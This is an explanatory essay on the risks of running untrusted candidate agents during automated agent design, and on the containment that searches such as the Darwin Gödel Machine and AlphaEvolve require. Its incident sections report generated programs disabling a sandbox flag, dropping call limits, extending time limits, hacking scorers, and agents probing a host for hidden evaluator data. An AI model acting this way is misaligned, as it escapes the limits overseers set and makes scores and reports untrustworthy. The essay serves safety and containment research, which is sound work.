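# Running untrusted candidate agents during automated agent design: the risks and the containment required

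## How automated agent design works, and why candidates have to be run

Automated agent design uses software to invent, test and improve AI agents, work that engineers otherwise do by hand. An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on the output, for example by running code or using tools. The model itself only turns text into text. The rest of the agent is called the scaffold: the prompts, the control flow that determines which call comes next, the tools, and any memory kept between calls. Agents that share a model can still differ widely in what they get done, so searching for better scaffolds can produce better agents.

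Scaffolds vary widely in how much they let an agent do. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) includes the code for a scaffold of about thirty lines. It sends the model a task, asks for criticism of the model's answer, and feeds the criticism into a new attempt, until the critic replies "True" or five rounds have passed. That agent has no tools. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) begins with an agent that has two tools, one for viewing and editing files and one for executing shell commands. Through the shell, the agent can do whatever its user account permits.

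A design search builds scaffolds automatically. A meta agent, itself a program driven by a language model, writes or edits a design, which is called a candidate until the search accepts it. A trial run executes the candidate on one task, and a scorer, made up of code and data, turns the trial run into a number. The meta agent builds new candidates from an archive of earlier ones and their scores. The loop does not require a person to read the code before it runs, so candidates are untrusted code, meaning code to treat as possibly harmful because nobody has established that it is safe.

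### Search space, search algorithm, evaluation function

Hu and colleagues divide a design search into three parts. They borrowed this formulation from neural architecture search, the automated search for neural network structures.

The search space determines which agents a search can produce. Promptbreeder, an earlier system, varies only the text of an agent's prompts. Other systems vary the connections in a graph of model calls. Hu and colleagues argue for writing the whole agent as code. Python can express any computation, so a search over Python programs could in principle reach any agent, with any combination of prompts, tools and workflow. Hu and colleagues also note that people can read code, which helps with debugging and safety. But the space of all Python programs also includes programs that delete files, run forever or send data to strangers.

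The search algorithm determines how to explore that space, and in particular how to divide effort between refining designs that already work and trying different ones.

The evaluation function scores each candidate. Hu and colleagues mention performance, cost, latency and safety as possible objectives, but their experiments optimise only performance. The search then doesn't select for anything the score leaves out. It can also reward objective hacking, where a candidate raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

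### Meta Agent Search

Hu and colleagues built the Meta Agent Search algorithm on this formulation. They wrote a framework of under 100 lines that handles routine matters such as querying a model and formatting prompts. A candidate is a single Python function, "forward", that takes a task and returns an answer.

The search starts from an archive that usually holds some hand-designed agents. It held five in the experiments on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The meta agent receives the framework code, the archive and an instruction to propose "interestingly new" agents that score well. It returns its reasoning, a name for the design and the function's complete code.

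The meta agent then reviews its own proposal in two self-reflection passes. In the first, it is prompted to assess whether the design is novel compared with the archive, identify implementation mistakes, and suggest improvements. In the second, it is prompted to revise the proposal again, using a list of known coding errors. Neither prompt mentions harm, so these passes check for originality and bugs but are not a security review.

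Then the candidate runs on validation tasks. If the code raises an error, the meta agent receives the error message and debugs the function, and the search runs it again. This can happen up to five times per design. The search then adds the agent and its score to the archive and starts the next iteration. It keeps low-scoring agents too, because their ideas can be useful later. The best ARC agent combined ideas from iterations 5, 11 and 12 that hadn't done especially well at the time.

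The ARC search ran for 25 iterations, with 20 validation questions and 60 test questions. Each agent answered the questions five times, because a model's answers vary from one sample to the next. GPT-4 was the meta agent, and the candidates ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. The best agent solved 13.7% of the test questions, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-designed agent. The search ran for 30 iterations in four other domains. Among these, the gain was largest in mathematics, where accuracy reached 53.4%, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-designed agent.

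In the ARC set-up, Hu and colleagues required candidates to answer by writing code for the grid transformation, and the framework gave them functions that execute this code. The meta agent wrote the candidate before the trial, and the model inside the candidate wrote further programs during it. This matters for containment because someone who had read every line of the candidate beforehand would have seen none of those later programs.

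### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same loop to coding agents, without a separate meta agent. The search starts with one agent that has a shell and a file editor, and each of the 80 iterations produces one new agent.

Each iteration starts by selecting a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its score and inversely proportional to its number of working children, so strong agents with few working children are selected most often. Every agent has some chance of selection. The parent then analyses the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a feature to add. It receives the proposal as a problem statement, in the same form as any other coding task, and implements the feature in a copy of its own codebase, which becomes the new candidate.

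Candidates are tested in stages to avoid spending money on weak agents. On SWE-bench, a benchmark in which the agent has to resolve real issues in software repositories, every candidate first attempts 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code. Those that pass attempt 50 more. A candidate that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140, for a total of 200. On Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, every candidate attempts 10 tasks, and those that solve over 40% of them attempt 50 more.

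Only agents that compile and can still edit a codebase enter the archive. The search runs each candidate to check this, and on SWE-bench only 51.3% of the generated agents passed. The first agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, and its best descendant solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the corresponding scores were 14.2% and 30.7%.

### When the candidate is also the editor

In Meta Agent Search, the meta agent stays the same throughout the search, and only the archive in its prompt grows. A bad candidate gets a bad score and, at worst, damages whatever it can reach during its own trial runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses self-modifying agents, which edit their own scaffold, so the candidate and the meta agent are the same program. This changes the risk in several ways.

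An agent that rewrites itself needs wider permissions than one that only takes a test. Both need the task files, but the self-rewriting agent needs write access to agent source code and read access to evaluation logs as well. It also runs more often, because an archived candidate runs again each time the search picks it as a parent. Its descendants inherit its faults, so if a modification changes how the agent handles errors or uses the shell, every descendant starts out with that change. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations if a benchmark fails to capture properties such as safety.

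The researchers also explicitly assume that an agent that scores better on coding tasks is better at modifying agents. This is plausible, since both are programming work, but the benchmark measures only performance on the coding tasks. The agents cannot change the outer loop, which selects parents and maintains the archive.

The reason to accept all this is better performance. When Zhang and colleagues kept the original agent as a permanent editor, to imitate Meta Agent Search, the best SWE-bench score was 39.0% instead of 50.0%.

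Other groups have varied this design. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), the next editor is always the best agent in the archive, judged on benchmark score, cost and time. The paper reports a rise from 17% to 53% on a 50-question sample of SWE-bench Verified. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the task agent and meta agent into one editable program, so the system can also change how it generates instructions for what to change, a step fixed by hand in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the editor compares one agent's runs on several tasks, or two agents' runs on the same task, instead of working from a single failed run.

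Some agents change themselves while they run, with no pause between writing a change and running it. The agent in *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) rewrites its own functions in the memory of the running process, a technique called monkey patching. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a related system, Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software issue. Reviewers cannot inspect a finished candidate before the trial run of such an agent, because its design keeps changing during the run.

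### Why the search cannot simply reason about candidates

Several of these systems take their name from a theoretical construction that did require a justification first. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, on one condition. A proof searcher inside the program must first derive a theorem stating that making this rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Utility is typically the expected sum of future rewards,

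u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ],

where t is the present moment and T the end of the machine's life. The proof proceeds from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the environment and the utility function itself.

Schmidhuber acknowledged that even a machine with unlimited computing power must pass over improvements that it cannot prove useful, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A realistic machine must also pass over improvements whose proofs need more time or memory than it has. The guarantee covers only what the axioms and the utility function describe, so a harmful side effect that the utility function does not penalize would not block a rewrite.

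Zhang and colleagues dropped the proof from the Darwin Gödel Machine because they consider it impossible in practice for almost any change worth making. Their example is a new testing tool, which seems likely to help a coding agent but may confuse it if the tool was tuned to a different set-up. Whether the tool helps also depends on how the model was trained and on the task. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore uses a benchmark instead, so it has to run a rewrite to find out whether it is beneficial, whereas Schmidhuber's machine runs a rewrite only after proving that it is.

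The other obstacle to reasoning in advance is the model, because much of what an agent does depends on the model's answers at run time. The thirty-line agent that criticises its own answers, for example, calls the model twice on one task and eleven times on another, depending on the critic's replies. An agent with a shell is far less predictable. Its source contains an instruction to execute whatever command the model returns, and that line looks the same whether the command lists a directory or erases it. Reading the code shows what the agent is able to do, but predicting what it will do would require knowing the model's reply to every prompt that might arise, and the only practical way to get those replies is to query the model.

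*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the need for trial runs. Its system, ELITE, proposes seven improvements to the current agent and implements each one separately. A language model then reads the seven implementations, works out which mechanisms are compatible, and writes a single successor that combines them. No candidate attempts a benchmark task during the search. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench, the agent still improved from 60.0% to 85.6%, close to the 86.7% that the Darwin Gödel Machine reached from the same starting point. On two benchmarks not used in the search, ELITE's agents did better than the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

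That result weakens the claim that a search has to score every candidate on tasks, but ELITE still has to execute candidates. It compiles and imports each one and runs assertions on it, then runs short tests of the combined successor's tool calls and main program flow. Importing a Python file executes the statements at its top level, so ELITE also runs untrusted code, if only briefly. ELITE also needs these checks. When Ren and colleagues removed them, the average score over three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the 62.7% of the agent they had started with.

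Their later measurements also show that a search without trial runs can miss large differences between candidates. After one search had finished, they tested the seven sibling candidates from a single step. Six solved between 76.7% and 83.3% of the tasks, and the seventh solved 3.3%. A variant of ELITE that tested the siblings and kept the best one reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, though in a single run and with weaker results on the other two benchmarks. Someone who cares about one particular benchmark therefore still has a reason to run the candidates, and everyone has to run the final agent eventually.

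### Three moments at which untrusted code executes

Containment means all the measures that keep the effects of a trial run within set limits. One such measure is the sandbox, an execution environment that limits the files, processes, network and resources a program can access. A boundary around the trial run alone is not enough, because untrusted code executes at three points in a design search.

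Candidate code first runs while a design is being written and repaired. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the parent agent, itself the product of earlier edits, has a live shell while it edits. Meta Agent Search repairs code after it has run and failed, and the repair doesn't undo anything the code wrote, deleted or sent before the error. ELITE's imports and short tests also run at this stage.

The candidate then goes through the trial, where it works on a task with its tools and the model's answers determine what it does next. This is the longest period of exposure, and the one in which code can appear that did not exist at the start.

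The last is scoring, which is easy to overlook because the candidate has finished by then, but the scorer often has to run the candidate's output. A scorer for SWE-bench or Polyglot runs tests against the code that the candidate has just edited, and the ARC scorer runs the candidate's program on the test grid. In the robotics tasks that Zhang and colleagues used for Hyperagents, the candidate writes a reward function and the scorer trains a simulated robot with it. Scoring avoids this exposure only when the scorer just compares text, as in the file-editing benchmark of Robeyns and colleagues, which measures how closely the edited file matches a target.

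## How trial runs differ from those in neural architecture search

Hu and colleagues took their three-part division of a design search from neural architecture search (NAS), which also runs thousands of untried designs. Classic NAS trial runs pose almost no containment problem because the candidates are written in a very narrow language.

### A trial run in classic NAS

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) searched for networks that classify the small images in the CIFAR-10 dataset. A recurrent network, the controller, describes each candidate as a string of tokens, each chosen from a short list. For each convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the image, the controller picks a filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. In some experiments it also picks the stride, the distance the filter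 moves at each step. It then picks which earlier layers feed into the current layer.

Code written by the researchers builds the network, trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 images and tests it on 5,000 others. The reward R is the cube of the best validation accuracy in the last five passes. The controller's weights θ then move in the direction

(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) · (Rₖ − b),

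where m is the number of candidates in the batch, aₜ is the t-th token of candidate k, and b is a moving average of earlier accuracies. Tokens from networks that beat the average become more likely. All that the controller learns from a trial run is the single number Rₖ.

The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports that this took two weeks, but another survey, *AutoML* (2019), reports 28 days. If all of that time went into these networks, each one used 21 or 42 GPU-hours. Zoph and Le also searched for recurrent cells, the repeated unit of a language-modelling network. The closed vocabulary for these cells had only two ways of combining inputs and four activation functions, but it still allowed about 6 × 10¹⁶ designs, far more than anyone could test. The search tried 15,000 of them.

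Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, replaced the controller with evolution. They kept a population of 100 networks. In each cycle, they drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate, changed the copy, trained it and removed the oldest network from the population. Each change either rerouted one connection or swapped one operation for another from a list of eight, mostly convolutions and pooling. The search trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days, or about 3.8 GPU-hours per network.

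Many of these candidates can fail. A network may learn nothing and waste hours of compute, or need more memory than the GPU has and crash. Its training may diverge, with numbers growing until they overflow. Zoph and Le also encountered "compilation failures", where layers did not fit together, and added rules to prevent them, such as padding the smaller layer with zeros. All of these failures stay inside the training job. The training program does open files and exchange data with other machines, but no token in the candidate can specify which file it opens or which address it contacts. The researchers know every kind of operation a candidate can perform, even though they don't know how accurate it will be.

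### The two kinds of trial run compared

| | Classic NAS | Automated agent design |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the candidate | Tokens from fixed menus of layers and connections | Usually Python and prompts, often with shell commands |
| Side effects | Use of GPU time and memory | Anything the code and tools can do to files, processes and other machines |
| Network and keys | The candidate needs neither | The candidate needs a route to a language model, usually behind a paid key, and some tasks need the internet |
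| Behaviour fixed before the run? | The operations are fixed; training sets only the weights | No, because the model's replies determine later steps |
| Cost per candidate | Roughly 4 to 40 GPU-hours in the two searches above | Model calls: 100 answers in the ARC search, 10 to 200 coding tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine |
| What a bad candidate can damage | Its own training job | Files, accounts, the scorer, the archive and outside systems, as far as its permissions extend |

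Most of the cost of running an agent comes from model calls, so researchers tend to measure it in fees. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), for example, records each design's mean accuracy and inference cost in dollars.

The NAS controller gets only a number back from a trial, but an agent search also gets text, such as the error messages in Meta Agent Search and the run logs in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A candidate can therefore produce text that ends up in the prompt of the model writing its successor. If that text contains something that looks like an instruction, the model might follow it.

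Hu and colleagues thought overtly malicious code was highly unlikely in their experiments, but warned that generated code could still act destructively because of the model's limited ability or alignment. They ran all of it in containers and inspected it by hand. They also expected automated design to help safety, since it can produce explicit workflows that people can audit. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025), however, describes the generated systems as difficult to audit or control before they run in a design loop. Which view is right depends largely on the agent, since a fixed sequence of prompts is much easier to review than an agent with a shell.

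### Which of the cheap substitutes carry over

Most groups lacked the compute for thousands of full training runs, so NAS researchers looked for ways to score a candidate with less computation. In an agent search, a working substitute for full trial runs would also reduce the number of times untrusted code runs.

Weight sharing brought one of the largest reductions in compute. In ENAS, every candidate is part of one large network and shares its weights instead of training its own. *AutoML* reports that ENAS needed about 10 hours on one GPU and was nearly 1,000 times faster than Zoph and Le's method. However, the survey's own figures for time and hardware imply that Zoph and Le's method used more than 50,000 times as many GPU-hours.

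Weight sharing doesn't help with agents, because the candidates usually share a trained model already. The expense comes from running the model, and different prompts get different replies. The search could store replies and reuse them when another candidate sends the same prompt, but candidates that differ meaningfully will soon send different prompts.

Learned performance predictors carry over better to agent design. In NAS, a predictor is trained on networks the search has already trained, then estimates the accuracy of new ones. *Multi-View Encoders for Performance Prediction in LLM-Based Agentic Workflows* (2025) explicitly applies this idea to agents. *GNNs as Predictors of Agentic Workflow Performances* (2025) uses a graph neural network to estimate how well a workflow will do on a task, without calling a language model. *GLOW* (2025) defines the problem as determining whether a workflow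 will produce the expected outcome "without actually executing the AW" (agentic workflow).

These predictors can reduce the number of trial runs, but training them requires running many workflows first. *GNNs as Predictors of Agentic Workflow Performances* trains its predictor to match performance measured in real runs. Such measurements are scarce for agents, so *Multi-View Encoders for Performance Prediction in LLM-Based Agentic Workflows* adds pretraining that doesn't need them. These predictors also estimate only success, so a workflow that answers correctly and then deletes a directory should get the same predicted score as one that only answers correctly. The search will normally still run the candidates that the predictor ranks highest.

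Other NAS methods score a network without training it. They give it random weights, pass some data through it and compute a quantity, such as the size of the gradients, that tends to correlate with later accuracy. An agent's scaffold has no untrained weights to measure. The nearest equivalent is to have a language model read the code, as ELITE does. A search that relies on this can miss large differences between candidates.

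Early stopping carries over to agent search better than other techniques from neural architecture search. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, stopped candidates that fell below the 75th percentile of accuracy in the population and saved 75% of the compute. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses staged tests in a similar way. A network's accuracy usually rises gradually, so a half-trained network gives some idea of the final result, but a software task often gives no score until the tests run at the end. An agent search therefore saves compute mainly by assigning fewer tasks.

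Testing a candidate agent on fewer tasks gives it fewer chances to do harm, but it has shell access from the first task. When neural architecture search stops a diverging network, there is nothing to repair, whereas an agent may have deleted or sent data before the search stops it.

NAS also saves compute by making each trial smaller. Real and colleagues searched with small networks and enlarged the best ones afterwards. An agent search can similarly test candidates with a cheaper model, as Hu and colleagues did. The scores may transfer to a stronger model, but evidence that a candidate behaves well is less likely to transfer, because a different model may send different commands through the same scaffold.

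### AutoML-Zero: whole programs, closed vocabulary

AutoML-Zero evolves complete programs, so it looks more like agent design than NAS. Each candidate has three functions. Setup prepares the memory, Predict produces an answer, and Learn adjusts the memory once the correct answer is available. The functions are plain lists of instructions drawn from 65 operations, which cover arithmetic, trigonometry, linear algebra and random numbers. These operations act only on a small virtual memory of numbers, vectors and matrices, and none of them can open a file, start a process or contact another machine. There is also no instruction for repeating a step, so the evaluator's loops determine how often each function runs.

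The search still had a lot of freedom. Even for a trivial task, good programs can be as rare as one in 10¹². Evolution arrived at neural networks trained by gradient descent, and later at refinements such as weight averaging. The raw programs are hard to read and full of instructions that contribute nothing, and each processor core tested between 2,000 and 10,000 of them per second, too fast for a person to review. The closed vocabulary made a security review unnecessary.

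The evaluator needs only simple limits. It stops a program when a number becomes infinite or undefined, when the error on a training example exceeds 100, or when the program takes more than four times as long as a plain neural network. During validation it runs only Predict and never writes the correct answer into the memory that Predict can read, so no instructions that evolution produces can copy the answer.

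### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: a model writes the code

In FunSearch, the search writes much less, but in a far more powerful language. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, applies it to problems such as cap sets, which ask for the largest set of points in a certain grid with no three on a line. The researchers wrote a skeleton that adds points in order of priority, and the language model wrote only the Python function that assigns the priorities. The system drew about a million samples from the model and typically tested them on 150 CPU evaluators, discarding programs that exceeded the time or memory limits or returned invalid output.

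In FunSearch, the model writes a function of at most about 20 lines that takes a point and returns a number. But a single line of ordinary Python can import a module that deletes files or opens a network connection. The program skeleton determines where the model writes but does not limit what the code can do, so the execution environment has to. The public FunSearch code does not include the sandbox for untrusted programs, so anyone who reuses it has to supply one.

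Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) present AlphaEvolve as FunSearch's successor. It edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. It needs thousands of model samples where FunSearch used millions, so each candidate can get a longer trial. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible, which is more than either of the classic NAS searches spent per candidate. AlphaEvolve screens out weak candidates with a cascade of tests, in which a program moves on to harder tests only after doing well on easier ones.

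In one example, a model modifies an image classifier by adding three blocks of layers and switching to a different training algorithm. Zoph and Le automated this kind of work with menus of options, but here the candidate is a Python program, and the trial run executes whatever that program contains.

Special comments in the file mark the code that AlphaEvolve may edit, and in this example the evaluation function lies outside them. The comments have no effect when the program runs. If the edited code runs in the same Python process as the evaluation function, it can replace that function in memory, using the same monkey patching that Gödel Agent applies to itself. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a paper on how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes a simpler form of objective hacking, in which a program returns a value of an unexpected type that causes the evaluation function to give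 a high score.

Such searches are no longer confined to one company. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve among the open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) analyses 121 runs of such systems, which generated 10,672 different programs. A typical run of 100 iterations made about 134 model calls, or about 1.3 per program.

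### Architecture search without the menus

Architecture searches have also moved towards free-form code. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) explains that conventional NAS depends on hand-made search spaces to ensure that candidates will execute. Classic NAS was therefore safe largely by accident, because the limits researchers set to get working networks also excluded every instruction that could do harm elsewhere.

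In *Delta-Based Neural Architecture Search* (Adhikari, Timofte and Ignatov, 2026), small language models edit existing network code instead of writing complete networks. Each of the three models produced 1,100 candidates. Short edits save tokens and are quicker to read, but a one-line edit can still add a harmful import. *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026), on language models as network designers, notes that deploying the generated code in the real world would require comprehensive security reviews. The code needs containment before deployment, because training a generated network already executes its code.

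Some recent systems use a language model but keep the candidates inside a closed space. *LM-Searcher* (2025) encodes architectures as numbers and trains a model to choose the next one from a pool. Because the model only chooses, a trial run is as harmless as one of Zoph and Le's if the pool contains standard layers. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), the risk changes between the two phases of the search. In the first, a model proposes architectures freely, and the system implements and trains each one. In the second, the system splits a good design into slots with several alternatives for each, and a conventional NAS algorithm tries combinations. A person could review each alternative once, before the algorithm starts combining them, instead of reviewing every candidate.

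*LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* describes LLMasTool, a system that represents each network as a tree of modules and changes the tree by fixed transformations, so no model writes new code for a candidate. However, it extracts the modules from arbitrary source code. If one of those modules opens a connection when it runs, every network containing it will do so too. Restricting candidates to a fixed set of modules therefore gives protection only if the modules themselves are safe.

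Some agent searches also restrict what a candidate can do. The workflows in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* consist of model calls, each with a prompt template and a temperature setting, joined by operators from a fixed vocabulary. If none of those operators runs code or uses a tool, a bad workflow can waste money and give wrong answers, but it can't delete a file. A trial run of the workflow is then safer than one of an image classifier written freely in Python, even though only the workflow is an agent.

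### Privileges that a candidate cannot do without

These cases support judging a trial run by what the candidate's language can express and what its process has permission to do. The name of the search is a poor guide to either. But language and privileges determine only the worst that can happen, not how likely it is. A model asked to improve an image classifier has little reason to write code that contacts a stranger's server, and most of its programs will just train a network.

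Agents still differ in practice from the other programs that models write, because they need some of the privileges that make them dangerous. A FunSearch function needs only its arguments, so an operator can remove its network access, keys and write permissions without lowering its score. A generated image classifier needs a GPU and training data, but usually not internet access. An agent can't attempt the task without access to its language model.

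The same search software can therefore require very different containment in different projects. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) presents a general system for evolving programs and also uses it to evolve an agent for AIME, a mathematics competition. Each candidate agent receives a function for querying a language model, limited to 10 calls per question. The published code imports an unlimited query function, wraps a counter around it and passes the wrapped version to the candidate. Both versions are available within the same Python program, so an evolved agent could import the unlimited one unless something outside the program enforces the limit.

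## What has gone wrong when research systems ran their own code

Published accounts of earlier runs give some idea of what generated code has done, though many are short passages in papers about something else.

### Six kinds of damage and four causes

A trial run can damage the machine and its data, use up the compute or model budget, expose credentials such as the keys to paid services, harm outside parties, or corrupt the score. It can also harm later candidates through what it leaves in the archive.

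Whether the damage recurs depends partly on its cause. An error such as an endless loop usually doesn't raise the score, so the search does not select for it. If breaking a limit raises the score, the search keeps that candidate and builds on it, whether or not a model planned the violation. An outside attacker can plant instructions in a task or web page that the candidate reads, and can adapt to defences. A model with its own aims might do damage that helps neither the task nor the score, and might behave better when it detects a test.

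*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes only between adversarial manipulation and ordinary adaptation. In a design search, it is also useful to distinguish an agent's errors from its pursuit of a higher score, because selection affects them differently.

The table lists examples by damage and cause. It has no column for a model with aims of its own because none of the cited work attributes damage to that.

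| Damage to | Plain error | Pursuit of the score | Outside attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and data | Nearly a terabyte of checkpoints | Deleted reference files | No example |
| Compute or model budget | Multiplying processes | Ignored call limits, attempts to extend time limits | No example |
| Credentials | No example | No example | No example |
| Outside parties | No example | Crashed rival programs in a game tournament | No example |
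| Score | A bug that gave an accuracy above 1,000% | Hidden tests recovered from version history | No example |
| Later candidates | Old scores that kept unsafe programs in use | Selection of rule-breaking programs to write the next ones | Insecure rules planted through poisoned tasks |

### The AI Scientist: processes, disk space and time limits

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that proposes machine-learning experiments, writes and runs the code, and drafts a paper about the results. Like automated agent design, it runs generated code that perhaps nobody has read. When an experiment fails or exceeds its time limit, a coding assistant receives the error and tries to fix the code, up to four times. The system had minimal sandboxing.

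In one run, the generated code included a system call that relaunched the script, and Python processes multiplied until a person had to intervene. In another, the code saved a checkpoint (a copy of the network's current state) after every training update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Both look like plain errors. Saving checkpoints is normal practice, but this code did it far too often.

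When some experiments ran too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the time limit instead of making the experiments faster. One likely explanation is that the repair loop prompts the assistant to fix the time-out, and a longer limit would do that. The system also occasionally imported unfamiliar Python libraries, which meant running code that neither the researchers nor the model had written.

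The same freedom sometimes helped. Lu and colleagues had forgotten to create an output folder in one of their templates, and in every run that produced a paper, the system had found and fixed the mistake. A missing folder and a time limit can both stop an experiment from finishing, and the error message alone doesn't show which one the researchers want to keep.

The system generated about 50 ideas with each of four models in the language-modelling experiments alone. But Lu and colleagues describe the failures as individual cases, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate. They recommend containers, restricted internet access and storage limits.

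### STOP: dropped limits and a disabled sandbox

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) studied a program called an improver, which takes a piece of code and a function that scores it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the best one. STOP then runs the improver on its own source code to produce the next improver.

The researchers limited how often an improver could call the model and the scoring function. When they did not strictly enforce these limits, most generated programs still followed them at first, but programs that ignored them scored better, so the improver selected those. When revising the first improver's code, the model often removed the limits written into it, for "simplification". At least one program tried to create a new model object with a larger allowance.

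Zelikman and colleagues also measured how often a model removed a sandbox. The first improver's scoring call contained the setting "use_sandbox=True". They had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each write 10,000 independent improvements and repeated the test with a comment warning the model not to change the setting. The table shows the share of programs that appeared to run code outside the sandbox, with 95% confidence intervals.

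| Comment in the code | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.42% (0.31 to 0.57%) | 0.12% (0.07 to 0.21%) |
| Warning not to change the setting | 0.46% (0.35 to 0.61%) | 0.17% (0.11 to 0.27%) |

Both rates were slightly higher with the warning, though the differences could easily be chance. GPT-4, the stronger model, removed the sandbox more than twice as often as GPT-3.5. The researchers found nothing explicitly malicious in the models' plans. In code comments, the models typically gave efficiency as the reason for removing the sandbox.

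These figures come from checking the text of the code, without running it, for "use_sandbox=False" or "exec(", a Python command that runs text as code. The check could therefore count a harmless use of "exec" and miss a program that avoided the sandbox in some other way. It also covered only one round of rewriting. A full search would then select among the rewritten programs, and the experience with call limits suggests that selection can make violations more common if they improve a program's score.

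STOP also produced code that scored an accuracy of over 1,000% on one task. The accuracy formula counted matches between predictions and correct labels, but the code returned its predictions in an array of a different shape. This can happen when Python's numerical library compares every prediction with every label instead of comparing them in pairs. The mismatch may have begun as an ordinary bug, but a search that selects programs only by score will choose one with this bug over a correct one.

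Both systems are now history. They used models from 2023 and 2024, and the failures occurred where researchers had left limits weak or unenforced.

### Precedents from evolutionary computation

Similar failures appeared long before language models wrote code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about evolutionary searches, which randomly change programs or simulated creatures and usually let the best scorers reproduce.

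Several failures involve GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. In one experiment, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counted as sorted. In another project, the researchers limited CPU use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses no CPU time.

The case most relevant to containment involved a scorer that compared each program's output with correct output stored in files on disk. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and the scorer gave full marks when there was nothing to compare. Every other candidate got a perfect score too, so a single trial run had destroyed data and made the scores for the rest of the search meaningless.

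Simulated organisms have also evolved to behave differently under test. A researcher named Ofria wanted to stop such organisms from evolving to replicate faster. His system paused after each mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and removed any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates eventually rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they encountered them.

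Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up replication. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still replicate faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing organisms that would have out-replicated their ancestors. These organisms had no language model and no plan, so passing a test and then behaving differently is not, by itself, evidence that a program has aims.

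Damage can also reach other people's programs. In a 1997 university tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, one student entered a player produced by an evolutionary algorithm. It won many games by making a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

Researchers tend to remember and retell surprising results, so a collection like this shows what selection can produce but not how often.

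### Attempts to reach hidden data in recent searches

*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent parallel. It searches for programs, such as rules for packing items into bins, and uses agents to write them. The agents' code runs as ordinary processes on the host machine, without an operating-system sandbox. The researchers relied on rules about what the code could access, then audited the records to check whether it had followed them.

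In an early run on an equation-discovery task, an error message revealed the evaluator's location on the machine, and a candidate used that location to find training data it was not supposed to have. The researchers stopped returning full error messages to the affected set of agents and repeated those agents' runs.

The attempts continued, but none succeeded. In six of the repeated runs, 14 submissions tried to get information out of the evaluation, mostly by printing it or putting it in error messages. One also tried to load the training file from three guessed locations. In a separate run that still returned full error messages, an agent learned the evaluator's location and, despite an instruction in its prompt to stay in its own directory, wrote a script that searched the host's home and temporary directories for the evaluator's source code.

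Another agent got around a restriction that was part of the experiment. The researchers had removed the testing tool from some agents to measure how much it helps an agent to run its own tests. One of these agents first checked whether it would receive the text of an error message. Its candidate then simulated about 150 packing rules when it was loaded and returned their rankings in an error message. The agent obtained no hidden data and damaged nothing, but it regained the ability to run experiments.

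None of these attempts harmed another organisation. The clearest evidence of such harm comes from AI companies, where agents broke into outside systems during evaluations in 2026.

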